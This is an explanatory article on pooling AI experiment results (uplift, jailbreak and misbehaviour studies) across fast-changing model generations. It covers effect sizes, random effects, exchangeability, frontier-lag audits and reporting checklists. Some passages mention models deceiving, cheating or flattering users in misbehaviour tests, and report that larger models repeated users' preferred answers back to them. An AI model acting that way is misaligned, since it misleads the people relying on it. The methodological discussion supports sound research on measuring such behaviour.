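# Pooling AI experiment results across rapidly changing model generations

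## What meta-analysis does, and why frequent model releases strain it

Meta-analysis is a family of statistical methods for combining the results of separate studies into one estimate. Medical researchers, for example, use it to judge whether a treatment works when small trials disagree. Pooling gives a more precise estimate than a single small study can, and it measures how much the studies' results differ. It works best when the studies examine much the same thing. Experiments on AI models rarely meet that condition for long, because developers replace the models every few months, often before a study of the old one is published.

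Suppose an official is deciding whether to pay for AI assistants in a government department and wants a single estimate of how much faster people work with one. Six research groups have run trials comparing workers who had an assistant with workers who did not. Each group used the model that was current when its trial began, so the six trials cover six models released over two and a half years.

Uplift experiments like these measure how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. Jailbreak experiments measure how often a prompt written to bypass a model's safety training draws out a harmful answer. Misbehaviour experiments measure the share of test runs in which a model deceives, cheats, flatters or otherwise acts against its instructions.

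### From six trials to one number

An analyst begins by expressing every trial's result as an effect size, a number on a scale that all the trials share. For working speed a convenient choice is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$y = \ln\left(\frac{\text{speed with the assistant}}{\text{speed without it}}\right)$$

If people need 77 minutes for a task on their own and 60 minutes with the assistant, the ratio is about 1.28 and the effect size, its natural logarithm, is 0.25. On the log scale, a doubling of speed counts as +0.69 and a halving as −0.69, so the two cancel in an average.

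Each effect size has a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically be from the true value because of chance in who took part. With $n$ people in each group and a standard deviation $s$ in log working time, the standard error is $\sqrt{s^2/n + s^2/n}$. Fifty people per group and a standard deviation of 0.5 give 0.10. The six trials below are invented, and all have this standard error.

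| Release of the model tested (years after the first) | Effect (gain in log speed) | The same gain in per cent | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 11% | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 42% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 35% | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 65% | 6.25 |

The pooled estimate is a weighted average. Most methods of meta-analysis are variations on it, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The usual weight is the inverse of the squared standard error, so that precise studies count for more:

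$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}, \qquad SE(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

Here every weight is 1/0.01 = 100, so the pooled estimate is the plain mean, 0.25, or a speed gain of about 28%. These weights depend only on precision. If the first trial had recruited four times as many people, its standard error would have been 0.05 and its weight 400, and the pooled estimate would have dropped to 0.18, much closer to the result for the oldest model.

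What the 0.25 means depends on the model behind it. Under the common-effect model (many textbooks say "fixed-effect"), all six trials estimate one true effect $\mu$, and they differ only through sampling error: $y_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $SE_i^2$. The 95% confidence interval is $\hat\mu \pm 1.96 \times SE(\hat\mu)$, which gives 0.17 to 0.33. The assumption looks doubtful for these trials. Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from the pooled mean, each in units of its own sampling variance:

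$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i - \hat\mu)^2$$

The last column of the table shows each trial's contribution to Q, which totals 14. If all $k$ trials shared one true effect, Q would be about $k-1$, here 5, and would reach 14 or more by chance less than 2% of the time.

The random-effects model drops the assumption of a single effect. Each trial has a true effect of its own, and those true effects scatter around a mean:

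$$y_i = \mu + u_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

The new quantity, tau squared, is the variance of the true effects. A simple estimate of it, due to DerSimonian and Laird, takes the part of Q that exceeds its expected value and converts it back to the squared units of the effect size:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}\right) = \frac{14-5}{600-100} = 0.018$$

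Its square root is 0.13, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects in log speed. I squared expresses the same excess as a share of the observed variation:

$$I^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right) = \frac{9}{14} = 64\%$$

I squared compares true variation between studies with sampling error, so it rises when studies get more precise, even if the true variation stays the same. People often misread it as the amount of disagreement between studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of programmers' productivity and, separately, studies of students' learning. Tau squared, which measures true variation, was slightly lower for productivity (0.22 against 0.25), yet I squared was much higher (99% against 86%) because sampling error was far smaller in the productivity studies.

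With tau squared in hand, the analyst recomputes the weights as $w_i^* = 1/(SE_i^2 + \hat\tau^2)$. This evens them out, so that small studies gain influence relative to large ones. In the example the weights were equal already and the mean stays at 0.25, but its standard error grows from 0.041 to 0.068. The 95% confidence interval becomes

$$\hat\mu^* \pm 1.96 \times SE(\hat\mu^*) = 0.25 \pm 0.13, \quad \text{or } 0.12 \text{ to } 0.38.$$

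That is a gain of roughly 12% to 47% in speed. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean of the true effects. An official who is about to buy one particular system needs to know how far a single true effect may lie from that mean, and for this there is the prediction interval, which Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed in the following simple form:

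$$\hat\mu^* \pm t_{k-2} \sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(\hat\mu^*)^2}$$

The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ comes from Student's t distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. For six trials it is 2.78, and the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.67, or from 15% slower to 95% faster. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the use of the t distribution as an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in tau squared. Deeks and colleagues, however, now use $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which would narrow the interval to between −0.14 and 0.64. Six studies are also few for any formula of this type. In *pimeta*, Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2021) summarise simulations in which the simple interval was accurate only with more than 25 studies and an I squared above about 40%, while their own bootstrap method stayed accurate with as few as three studies. The interval for the six trials is therefore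 a rough guide to the spread.

Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, show why the difference between the two intervals matters in practice. They compared two hypothetical meta-analyses, each of ten trials of the same blood-pressure drug, with the same pooled effect (−0.33) and confidence interval (−0.48 to −0.18). In one, I squared was 0% and the drug had the same effect everywhere. In the other, I squared was 71% and the prediction interval ran from −0.76 to 0.09, so the drug might do nothing in some settings. They also found that none of 44 Cochrane reviews reporting a random-effects analysis correctly described the result as an average of differing effects.

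### What the average leaves out

The six trials' average of 0.25 is correct, but it describes a model from the middle of the period. The models' mean release date is 1.25 years into the period, and when effects rise fairly steadily, their mean is about the effect to expect at the mean date. The first three models averaged 0.12 and the last three 0.38. A department that signs a contract now will get the newest model, whose trial found 0.50, or an untested successor. The gap between the average and the effect of the model the department gets is probably wider than these trials show, because published studies lag behind the newest models.

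The average would suit an auditor who wants to know what the department gained over the whole two and a half years, if each model was in use for about the same time. Deeks and colleagues make a similar point in response to the old complaint that meta-analysts mix apples and oranges. They say mixing them is fair if the question is about fruit. The official, however, is asking about the next model.

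Random-effects analysis does not fix this, although it was designed for effects that differ. Suppose the results had come in the reverse order, with 0.50 for the oldest model and 0.05 for the newest. The mean, Q, tau squared, I squared and both intervals would be the same, because none of the formulas include release date. Yet an official would want to act very differently in the two cases. The prediction interval also ignores release order. It gives the range for a new study similar to the old ones, as if the next model were picked at random from the same two and a half years. Its lower end of −0.17 would be a surprising result for a successor to the model that scored 0.50.

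Higgins and colleagues call this assumption exchangeability. Effects are exchangeable if the analyst expects them to differ but cannot tell in advance which will be larger. Formally, the joint distribution of the true effects stays the same under any reordering of the studies. An analyst who believes that some known characteristic of the studies matters cannot assume this, but can still make the weaker assumption of partial exchangeability, in which the effects are exchangeable once the analyst has accounted for that characteristic. For AI models the obvious candidate is release date, which the analyst can account for by regressing effects on it (a form of meta-regression).

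More trials would not help either. If the six groups became 24, with four trials of each model and the same results, the confidence interval would shrink to between 0.19 and 0.31. The official's answer would look much more precise, but the newest model, at 0.50, would lie even further outside the interval.

This matters because the evidence suggests that AI capability rises from one model to the next rather than varying at random. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four successive OpenAI models on the same 615 questions with the same scoring. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9%, GPT-4.1 80.7%, GPT-5 84.9% and GPT-5.4 87.2%. The share of fully complete answers, a stricter measure, rose from 13.2% for the first model to 47.6% for the last. The mean of the four main scores is 79.2%, which is far above the first model's score and below each of the other three. Because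 the questions and scoring never changed, differences between studies cannot explain the rise. However, the benchmark tested the models working alone, and people's gains from using them may not grow at the same pace.

Undesirable traits can also change between model generations. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) covers four major version changes at four companies, including GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash. The newer model scored lower, which is better, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The reported probability of so lopsided a count by chance is 3 in 100,000, but that figure treats the comparisons as independent. Up to eight come from the same pair of models, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Anthropic pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5, differs in size class as well as generation. If the pattern is real, an average over old and new models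 overstates the undesirable traits in current ones. The pattern may not hold for every trait, since the same paper contrasts it with an earlier finding that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them.

Published syntheses already average across generations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates of how persuasive language models are compared with human writers and speakers, using models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The pooled difference was close to zero, with a Hedges' g of 0.02 (the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples). I² was 76%, which indicates real differences between the studies' results. Model family did not explain these differences to a statistically significant degree, but a test on 12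 estimates has little power. The effect of the model is also hard to separate from the effect of the format, because every GPT-3 experiment used a single written message and every Claude experiment used a conversation over several turns.

Maier and colleagues report a larger pooled productivity effect, a g of 0.33 with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58, based on 16 estimates from 14 studies of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and other tools. Putting their mean, standard error and tau squared into the formula above gives a prediction interval of about −0.71 to 1.37, which ranges from a serious loss to a very large gain. They also looked for change over time by adding the studies one by one in order of publication, and found that the running estimate settled at a modest gain and did not rise as models improved. This is a good reason not to assume that every effect grows with capability. It is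 weaker evidence that there is no trend, because a running average includes every old study and a study's publication date is a poor measure of the age of the model it tested.

### Drugs, devices and vaccines

Meta-analysis owes much of its reputation to drug trials, where a drug's molecule is the same in the first trial and the tenth. Patients, doses and lengths of follow-up vary, and the random-effects model handles that kind of variation reasonably well, since an analyst often can't predict which trial will show the larger effect. Old trials also remain useful, because a patient who starts the drug next year will take the same compound.

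Software breaks this arrangement even within one trial. *Designing and conducting interventional trials with passive-sensing applications on patient-owned smartphones* describes a randomised trial of the health app BD4QoL. Under standard rules, the intervention being tested must not change during a trial. But during this trial, Google shut down the service that supplied the app's step counts, and new versions of Android restricted its permissions. The team had to send fixes to patients who had already enrolled, and the last patients used a slightly different app from the first.

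Surgical devices pose the same problem in medicine, but more slowly. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and surgeons can pull it out with a device threaded through the blood vessels. The first randomised trials, published in 2013, found no benefit over clot-dissolving drugs. Trials published in 2015, most of which used newer devices, found a large benefit. Balami, Sutherland and colleagues (2015) pooled eight trials from both periods in *A systematic review and meta‐analysis of randomized controlled trials of endovascular thrombectomy*. They found that the procedure multiplied the odds of living independently after three months by 1.56, with an I squared of 75%. When they kept only the six trials in which more than half of the surgical group was actually treated with a device, the odds ratio rose to 2.23.

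The first figure would have misled a surgeon in 2015. But the second does not isolate the effect of better devices, because one of the six trials used older devices for nearly all its surgical patients, and the later trials also confirmed the blocked artery before enrolling anyone and treated patients sooner. Products tend to improve at the same time as people get better at using them and researchers get better at testing them. The persuasion studies show that the same is true of AI assistants.

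With vaccines, the target changed. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2022) drew on 57 studies and pooled them separately for each variant of the virus. Full vaccination was 88.0% effective against Alpha, 77.8% against Delta and 55.9% against Omicron. A single average over all the studies would have depended largely on how many came from each wave. Researchers at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, went further and changed the question as the virus changed. They kept a living review, which they updated at intervals with new searches and estimates. The second interim analysis, *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Harder, Külper-Schiek and colleagues, 2021), covered only Delta, and the third, *Facing the Omicron variant*, turned to Omicron.

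Harder and colleagues also found that protection against mild illness was 10 to 20% lower for Delta than for Alpha, while protection against severe disease held up fully. Discarding all the Alpha studies as obsolete would therefore have lost good information about hospital admissions, while keeping them all would have overstated protection against mild illness.

AI experiments combine both difficulties. An AI assistant improves over time, as the stroke device did. A published jailbreak prompt is more like the vaccine, because its wording stays fixed while the models it is used against change. Estimating the effect separately for each variant worked for vaccines, but it requires enough studies of each. Zeng and colleagues had 47 sets of results for Delta and only three for Omicron, which was then a few months old. AI research seldom has as many results for a whole field as they had for Delta.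 *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, reports that a recent synthesis covering science and technology subjects found four studies in mathematics up to May 2026, for all models together.

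## Deciding which AI systems the estimate covers, and what to record

The official choosing an assistant and the auditor reviewing past spending could start from the same six trials and need different numbers. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analyst wants to measure the estimand, and its definition includes the population it refers to. A reviewer of drug trials can leave much of this unsaid because readers know which molecule the trials concern. A reviewer of AI experiments has to state which systems the estimate covers, and should do so before searching for studies, because that choice determines which studies to include, which details to extract and which standard error to report.

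### Four meanings of "the effect of AI"

| Question | Who might ask it | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| What was the average effect of the models already tested? | An auditor reviewing past spending | A result for each model, and weights that reflect how much people used it |
| What is the effect of one named model? | A buyer with a contract for that model | Several results for that exact version, in similar settings |
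| What is the effect of today's frontier models? | A regulator judging current risks | Results on recent models, test dates, and a rule for what counts as the frontier |
| What will the effect of the next model be? | An official planning a purchase | Results on many models, and a defensible account of how effects change between them |

The auditor's question is the easiest because it requires no assumption about AI models outside the data. Domínguez Islas and Rice (2018), in *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis*, distinguish the common-effect (or "fixed-effect") model from the fixed-effects (plural) model, which lets each study have its own true effect and estimates a weighted average of those effects. Both use the same formulas for the estimate and its standard error. The interval of 0.17 to 0.33 for the six trials, which looked too narrow under the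 common-effect model, is therefore a fair answer to the auditor, though it applies only to the six AI models tested.

Precision weights may still be wrong for an audit, since they favour whichever model had the largest trial. Suppose staff spent half their assisted hours on the newest model and a tenth on each of the others. The average weighted by use is then 0.35 with a standard error of 0.055. This is a speed gain of 42%, compared with 28% from the plain average.

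A buyer who has already signed for the newest model could use only its own trial result, 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10. Random-effects analysis offers a more stable estimate by pulling each result toward the overall mean. Higgins and colleagues give the weight on the mean as $\lambda = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance. Here $\lambda$ is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.018) = 0.36, and the buyer's estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.41. This adjustment makes sense if 0.50 was probably high by chance, but much less sense if the buyer had reason to expect the newest model to do best, because the mean then consists mostly of results from worse products.

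A developer can also change a model without changing its name. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists these silent updates as one of the threats to experiments on language models, because a change between two waves of data collection can look like a treatment effect. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist under which any claim beyond how a system behaved at a certain time counts as a generalisation, including the claim that it will behave the same way later.

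The regulator needs a definition of "frontier". *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, defines it as the publicly available model with the highest score on a capability index at the time of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor also define a frontier that most organisations could afford, the best model costing at most ten times as much per token as the cheapest basic one, but they lacked the historical prices to apply it. The second definition would be more useful to a hospital buying a mid-priced assistant, and the first to a regulator worried about misuse by well-funded groups. Under either definition, applying old results to current models requires further argument. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a GPT-4 study whose results may not apply to GPT-4o, even on similar tasks.

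### Exchangeability and the models researchers choose

Random-effects analysis seems designed to answer the official's question about the next model, and its answer depends on exchangeability, the condition that nobody could rank the effects in advance. Exchangeability is a judgement of similarity. Higgins and colleagues correct the common misreading that it requires the studies to be a random sample from a population of studies. They could hardly be one, since researchers design each study in the light of earlier ones.

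An analyst can test whether studies are exchangeable by hiding the results and trying to rank the effects from the list of systems tested. Most people could not do better than chance if the list named six hospitals using one drug, but they could if it ran from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* describes the requirement in terms of effect modifiers, which are characteristics that change the size of an effect. Exchangeable studies have similar effect modifiers, though nobody can verify this directly. For AI experiments, the likely modifiers include the model's capability, its size class, its access to tools and the skill of its users. Several of these rise together over time.

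The choice of models adds to the problem, because researchers tend to test famous, cheap or accessible ones. In the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited, four families (OpenAI's GPT models, Claude, Gemini and Llama) supplied 87% of the main models they could identify. GPT-4 was the most common main model in every quarter from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the main model was still GPT-3.5 or older, although most of those papers gave its name only as "ChatGPT" and the auditors had to infer the version. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examines in detail 40 publications from the year to July 2026, all of which included an OpenAI system. Iacono picked the 40 for variety, so this result is weak evidence about the whole field, but in a clinical review of 4,609 studies that Iacono cites, OpenAI systems made up 65.7% of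 the models evaluated.

A pooled mean over such studies describes the models researchers chose to test, with extra weight on those they tested most often. An analyst can do better by starting from a list of models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put one survey question to every usable model in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many developers' models. The catalogue held 452 entries on 5 November 2026. Removing duplicates left 344 models, of which 241 had valid answers and complete records. Starting from a list lets readers see which population the average covers and how many models dropped out. But the list covers only models available on one day, so a forecast about the next model needs a further assumption about how successors differ.

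### How far the tested models trail the frontier

The regulator's question and the auditor's would have similar answers if studies covered the newest models almost as soon as they came out. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far apart the answers are. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or coding, and reported a numerical result. Gringras and Salahshoor then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

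Among the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the median paper was about ten months behind the frontier when the test was run, not counting any publication delay.

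The estimated gap depends on when the tests took place, which most papers don't report. Only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers with usable full text gave a test date. For the rest, the auditors assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months at the frontier's pace. The overall median is 14.84 points if every undated test took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if it took place a year earlier.

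The closeness of 3.83 to 3.52 suggests that researchers often run their tests well over 180 days before publication. If so, under the standard assumption their models are compared with a frontier that did not yet exist when the tests were run. But papers that state a test date may also differ in other ways. About 28% of the medical papers stated one, compared with 5% of the coding papers. In the audit, the gap stayed above zero under every assumed date and on two other capability scales. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

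Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The auditors counted 2,659 papers that mentioned "ChatGPT" with no version as using GPT-3.5. Leaving those papers out lowered the median to 7.49, and assuming that each had used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT lowered it to 2.21. Among 189 papers they checked whose full text named the model, the GPT-3.5 assumption had overstated the gap in 119 and understated it in none.

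The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onward, so it did not grow steadily. It was smallest in 2024, when researchers had moved to GPT-4 and few other models scored much higher. Analysts should therefore be wary of correcting old studies by a constant 4.07 points a year. The gap also does not show whether a given paper's conclusion would change with a newer model, because the auditors repeated none of the experiments.

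Abstracts rarely give these details. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of them (confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication. A language model labeled the abstracts, and the estimate corrects its labels using 231 papers that two people had coded. Using only one coder's labels gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder, so "about half" is safe. A reviewer who sorts studies by the claims in their abstracts would put about half of them under the wrong question, counting results for one model in one configuration as evidence about AI in general.

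*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, between January 2023 and June 2026. It measured the lag from the newest release of any model family named in a title or abstract to the paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) to 6.08 (about eighteen months). Some of that rise is automatic, because a discontinued model gets a quarter older every quarter. If the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023, the lag would have grown by an estimated 0.753 quarters per quarter. The observed rate was 0.329, so the move to newer models offset 56% of that growth.

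Randomised trials, which medical reviewers would trust most, tested models about 4.6 quarters older than other empirical studies did. The gap seems to arise because trials more often named model families that developers had stopped updating, rather than because trials take a long time. About 62% of trials named such a family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials lagged no more than other designs, although only 22 trials fell in that group. An analysis based on means gave a smaller difference for trials, 1.57 quarters, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

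Reviewers often admit only randomised trials, to avoid bias. In this literature, that rule would also change the estimand by moving the estimate toward discontinued models. A reviewer with the regulator's question might do better to keep the newer, less rigorous studies and analyse study design as a separate characteristic. The medical figures cover only the half of records that name a datable model in the title or abstract, and coverage ranges from 87% of comparative evaluations to 27% of reviews.

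### What to extract from each study

A synthesis needs a row of data for each result, and the row has to identify the system tested: the exact model version together with its settings. The settings can matter more than the version. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the way testers set up a model made a much larger difference on certain agentic tasks than the model's version did. At a minimum, the analyst should record the following:

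- the exact version, as the provider's own identifier gives it;
- the tier, meaning the model's size class within its family, such as Opus or Sonnet;
- whether reasoning mode was on, and at what level of effort;
- which tools the system could use, including web search and code execution;
- the dates of the tests, as distinct from the date of publication.

Model tier needs its own entry because release date does not capture it. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet came out on the same day but have clearly different ECI scores. An analyst who recorded only dates would treat Sonnet, the smaller and cheaper model, as equal to Opus.

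Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, called VERSIO-AI. The current draft, version 1.2, has 13 items, which also work well as an extraction form. The last column below shows how a synthesis can use each one.

| Item | Information | Use in a synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact model identifier | Links results on the same model across studies |
| 2 | Provider and means of access | Separates a consumer website from a fixed version reached through code |
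| 3 | Dates of access or testing | Places the result in time and flags possible silent updates |
| 4 | Tier, and the reason for choosing it | Distinguishes small models from old ones |
| 5 | Whether the claim concerns the frontier, deployed systems or one tier | Matches the study to one of the four questions |
| 6 | Comparator: whether there is one, its type and version | Defines the contrast that the effect size expresses |
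| 7 | Reasoning mode on or off | Identifies the system tested |
| 8 | Reasoning effort or budget | Identifies the system tested |
| 9 | Tools and retrieval | Identifies the system tested |
| 10 | Scaffolding, agent framework and number of turns | Identifies the system tested |
| 11 | Prompting strategy | Explains differences between studies of one model |
| 12 | Sampling settings and runs per item | Needed to check the standard error |
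| 13 | Match between conclusion and evidence | Flags claims wider than the test |

The proposal treats items 1, 5 and 7 as essential. A separate specification for the same checklist would have journals reject papers that lack items 1 and 3, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two. For a synthesis, the test date matters more than the type of claim, because an analyst can usually work out what type of claim a paper makes but cannot work out when the tests were run.

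The checklist omits some details an analyst needs. Iacono's proposed "Model Facts" add the system prompt, the region, the cost and, where a model scored the answers, which model did so. The analyst should also give each paper, experiment, model and model family its own code, to be able to group results that share any of them later.

Many of the cells will be empty. Of the papers testing a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% reported in the abstract whether it was on, and 21.2% did so in the full text. Only 5.6% of full texts on tool-capable models mentioned tool use. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every applicable setting. Iacono found a precise model identifier in seven of 40 records, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues found one, or an equivalent detail such as an access date, in only half of the randomised trials that named a model. An analyst should record missing details as "not reported",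 never as a likely default, and then repeat the synthesis assuming first the earliest and then the latest version the study could have used. It is also worth emailing the authors to ask. Rerunning the experiment often isn't possible because commercial providers no longer offer many older models, as *The One-Word Census* (2026) notes.

Even identifying the main model in a paper can be hard. In the Frontier Lag audit, two human coders agreed on it with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the audit's preset minimum of 0.80. Extracting one row for every model tested reduces this problem because the analyst doesn't have to pick a main one.

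### Choosing a scale for the effects

Most effect sizes in a synthesis should be contrasts, meaning differences between two conditions within one study. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* explains why with trials of two dental treatments. Patients in some trials have worse teeth and some surgeons have more skill, so the average outcome of one treatment is not comparable across trials. The difference between the two treatments within a trial is much more comparable, because both groups draw on the same pool of patients and surgeons. Likewise, in uplift trials, hard tasks slow down people with and without the assistant, so comparing the two groups removes much of the effect of task difficulty. A raw rate, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed on one model, has no second condition to offset such differences, so pooling it requires more care.

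Three measures cover most AI experiments, and the kind of outcome largely settles which to use.

Log ratios suit quantities with a true zero, such as time, cost, or the number of tasks finished. They don't depend on the units, and exponentiating the pooled value gives a percentage that an official can use. They can't be used when an average is zero or negative, and they make little sense for test scores, where zero is arbitrary.

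Odds ratios suit outcomes that either happen or do not, such as solving a task. If $a$ people succeed and $b$ fail with the assistant, and $c$ succeed and $d$ fail without it, then

$$y = \ln\left(\frac{a/b}{c/d}\right), \qquad SE(y) = \sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d}$$

With 60 successes in 100 against 50 in 100, the odds ratio is 1.5, the log odds ratio is 0.41 and its standard error is 0.29. Odds ratios are more useful than percentage-point gains when baselines differ. An assistant that multiplies the odds by 1.5 lifts success from 50% to 60% on hard tasks and from 90% to 93% on easy ones, whereas a gain of ten percentage points would be impossible for people who already succeed 95% of the time. Readers often take an odds ratio of 1.5 to mean "50% more successes", so the analyst should translate the result back into percentages at a stated baseline. The log odds ratio and its standard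 error cannot be calculated if either group has no successes or no failures, which happens often with rare behaviour.

Hedges' g suits studies that measure one underlying quality on different scales:

$$g = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{s}\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and the bracket corrects for small samples. This measure suits education research because each study sets its own exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares trials that gave some students access to AI and then examined everyone without it. It calculated effects from the reported means and standard deviations. Where a study had already standardised its scores, it could use the reported coefficients directly.

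Because g divides the effect by the standard deviation, it depends on how much participants vary. In the invented trials, a gain of 0.25 in log speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a g of about 0.50. If the participants varied twice as much, the same gain would give 0.25. A mixed group of novices and experts will therefore produce a smaller g than a uniform group, even if the assistant saves everyone the same share of their time. The distortion can be severe when models replace human participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that models often give less variable answers than people, which inflates effect sizes. Analysts with times or counts should prefer log ratios and keep g for scores that have no common unit.

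### Forty effects from six models

A typical dataset has many more results than models. Suppose a search finds 40 effect sizes from studies that used only six models. The ordinary random-effects formulas would treat the 40 as independent draws, but two trials of GPT-4o share whatever is peculiar to GPT-4o.

The same mistake occurs inside single experiments. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes researchers who analyse 1,000 outputs of one model as if they came from 1,000 participants, and so get confidence intervals that are far too narrow. Repeated runs measure each model's answer more reliably, but they don't increase the number of models. In the OpenRouter survey, the reliability of a model's answer was 0.54 for one run of the question and 0.85 for the average of five runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

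A multilevel model gives each source of shared variation its own term:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + s_i + m_j + f_{g(j)} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

In this equation $y_{ijk}$ is the $k$-th result from study $i$ on model $j$. The term $s_i$ is what all results from that study have in common, $m_j$ is what all results on that model have in common, and $f_{g(j)}$ is shared by the whole family $g$ to which the model belongs. Each has a variance that the analyst estimates from the data, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is sampling error. Studies and models are crossed, meaning that one study may test several models and one model may appear in several studies, so the software must allow for both groupings at once. When the data are roughly balanced, with $S$ studies, $M$ models, $F$ families and $N$ results,

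$$SE(\hat\mu)^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_f^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N}$$

Only the last term shrinks when researchers publish more results on the same models in the same studies.

If true effects vary between the six models with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other sources of variation are ignored, the standard error for generalising over models is 0.3/√6 = 0.12. Treating the 40 effects as independent gives 0.3/√40 = 0.05. With a mean effect of 0.25, the smaller standard error gives a confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.34, which looks like firm evidence of a benefit. The larger one gives −0.06 to 0.56, using the t distribution with five degrees of freedom because there are only six models. Collecting 400 results on the same six models would leave the standard error at 0.12, and halving it would require testing 24 models.

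Uneven coverage raises the standard error further. If 30 of the 40 effects came from one popular model and two from each of the other five, the plain average would have a standard error of 0.23, as if the data contained fewer than two models. The multilevel model reduces this problem by weighting the six models more equally. Similarity within model families also raises the standard error. If the six models came from three families, and 0.04 of the 0.09 variance lay between families, the standard error would rise from 0.12 to 0.15.

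Whether to use the larger standard error depends on the question. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) divides the conditions of an experiment into fixed factors, which a claim takes as given, and random factors, over which it generalises. In its example of chess puzzles for language models, the starting position is random and the number of worked examples in the prompt is fixed, so the conclusion extends only to new positions. The AI model is a fixed factor for the auditor and the buyer, so $\sigma_m$ drops out of the standard error. It is a random factor for the official, and $\sigma_m$ dominates. The effect for a single new model is harder to predict than the mean effect. With the figures above, it could lie 0.83 above or below the average, even if the new model were exchangeable with the other six.

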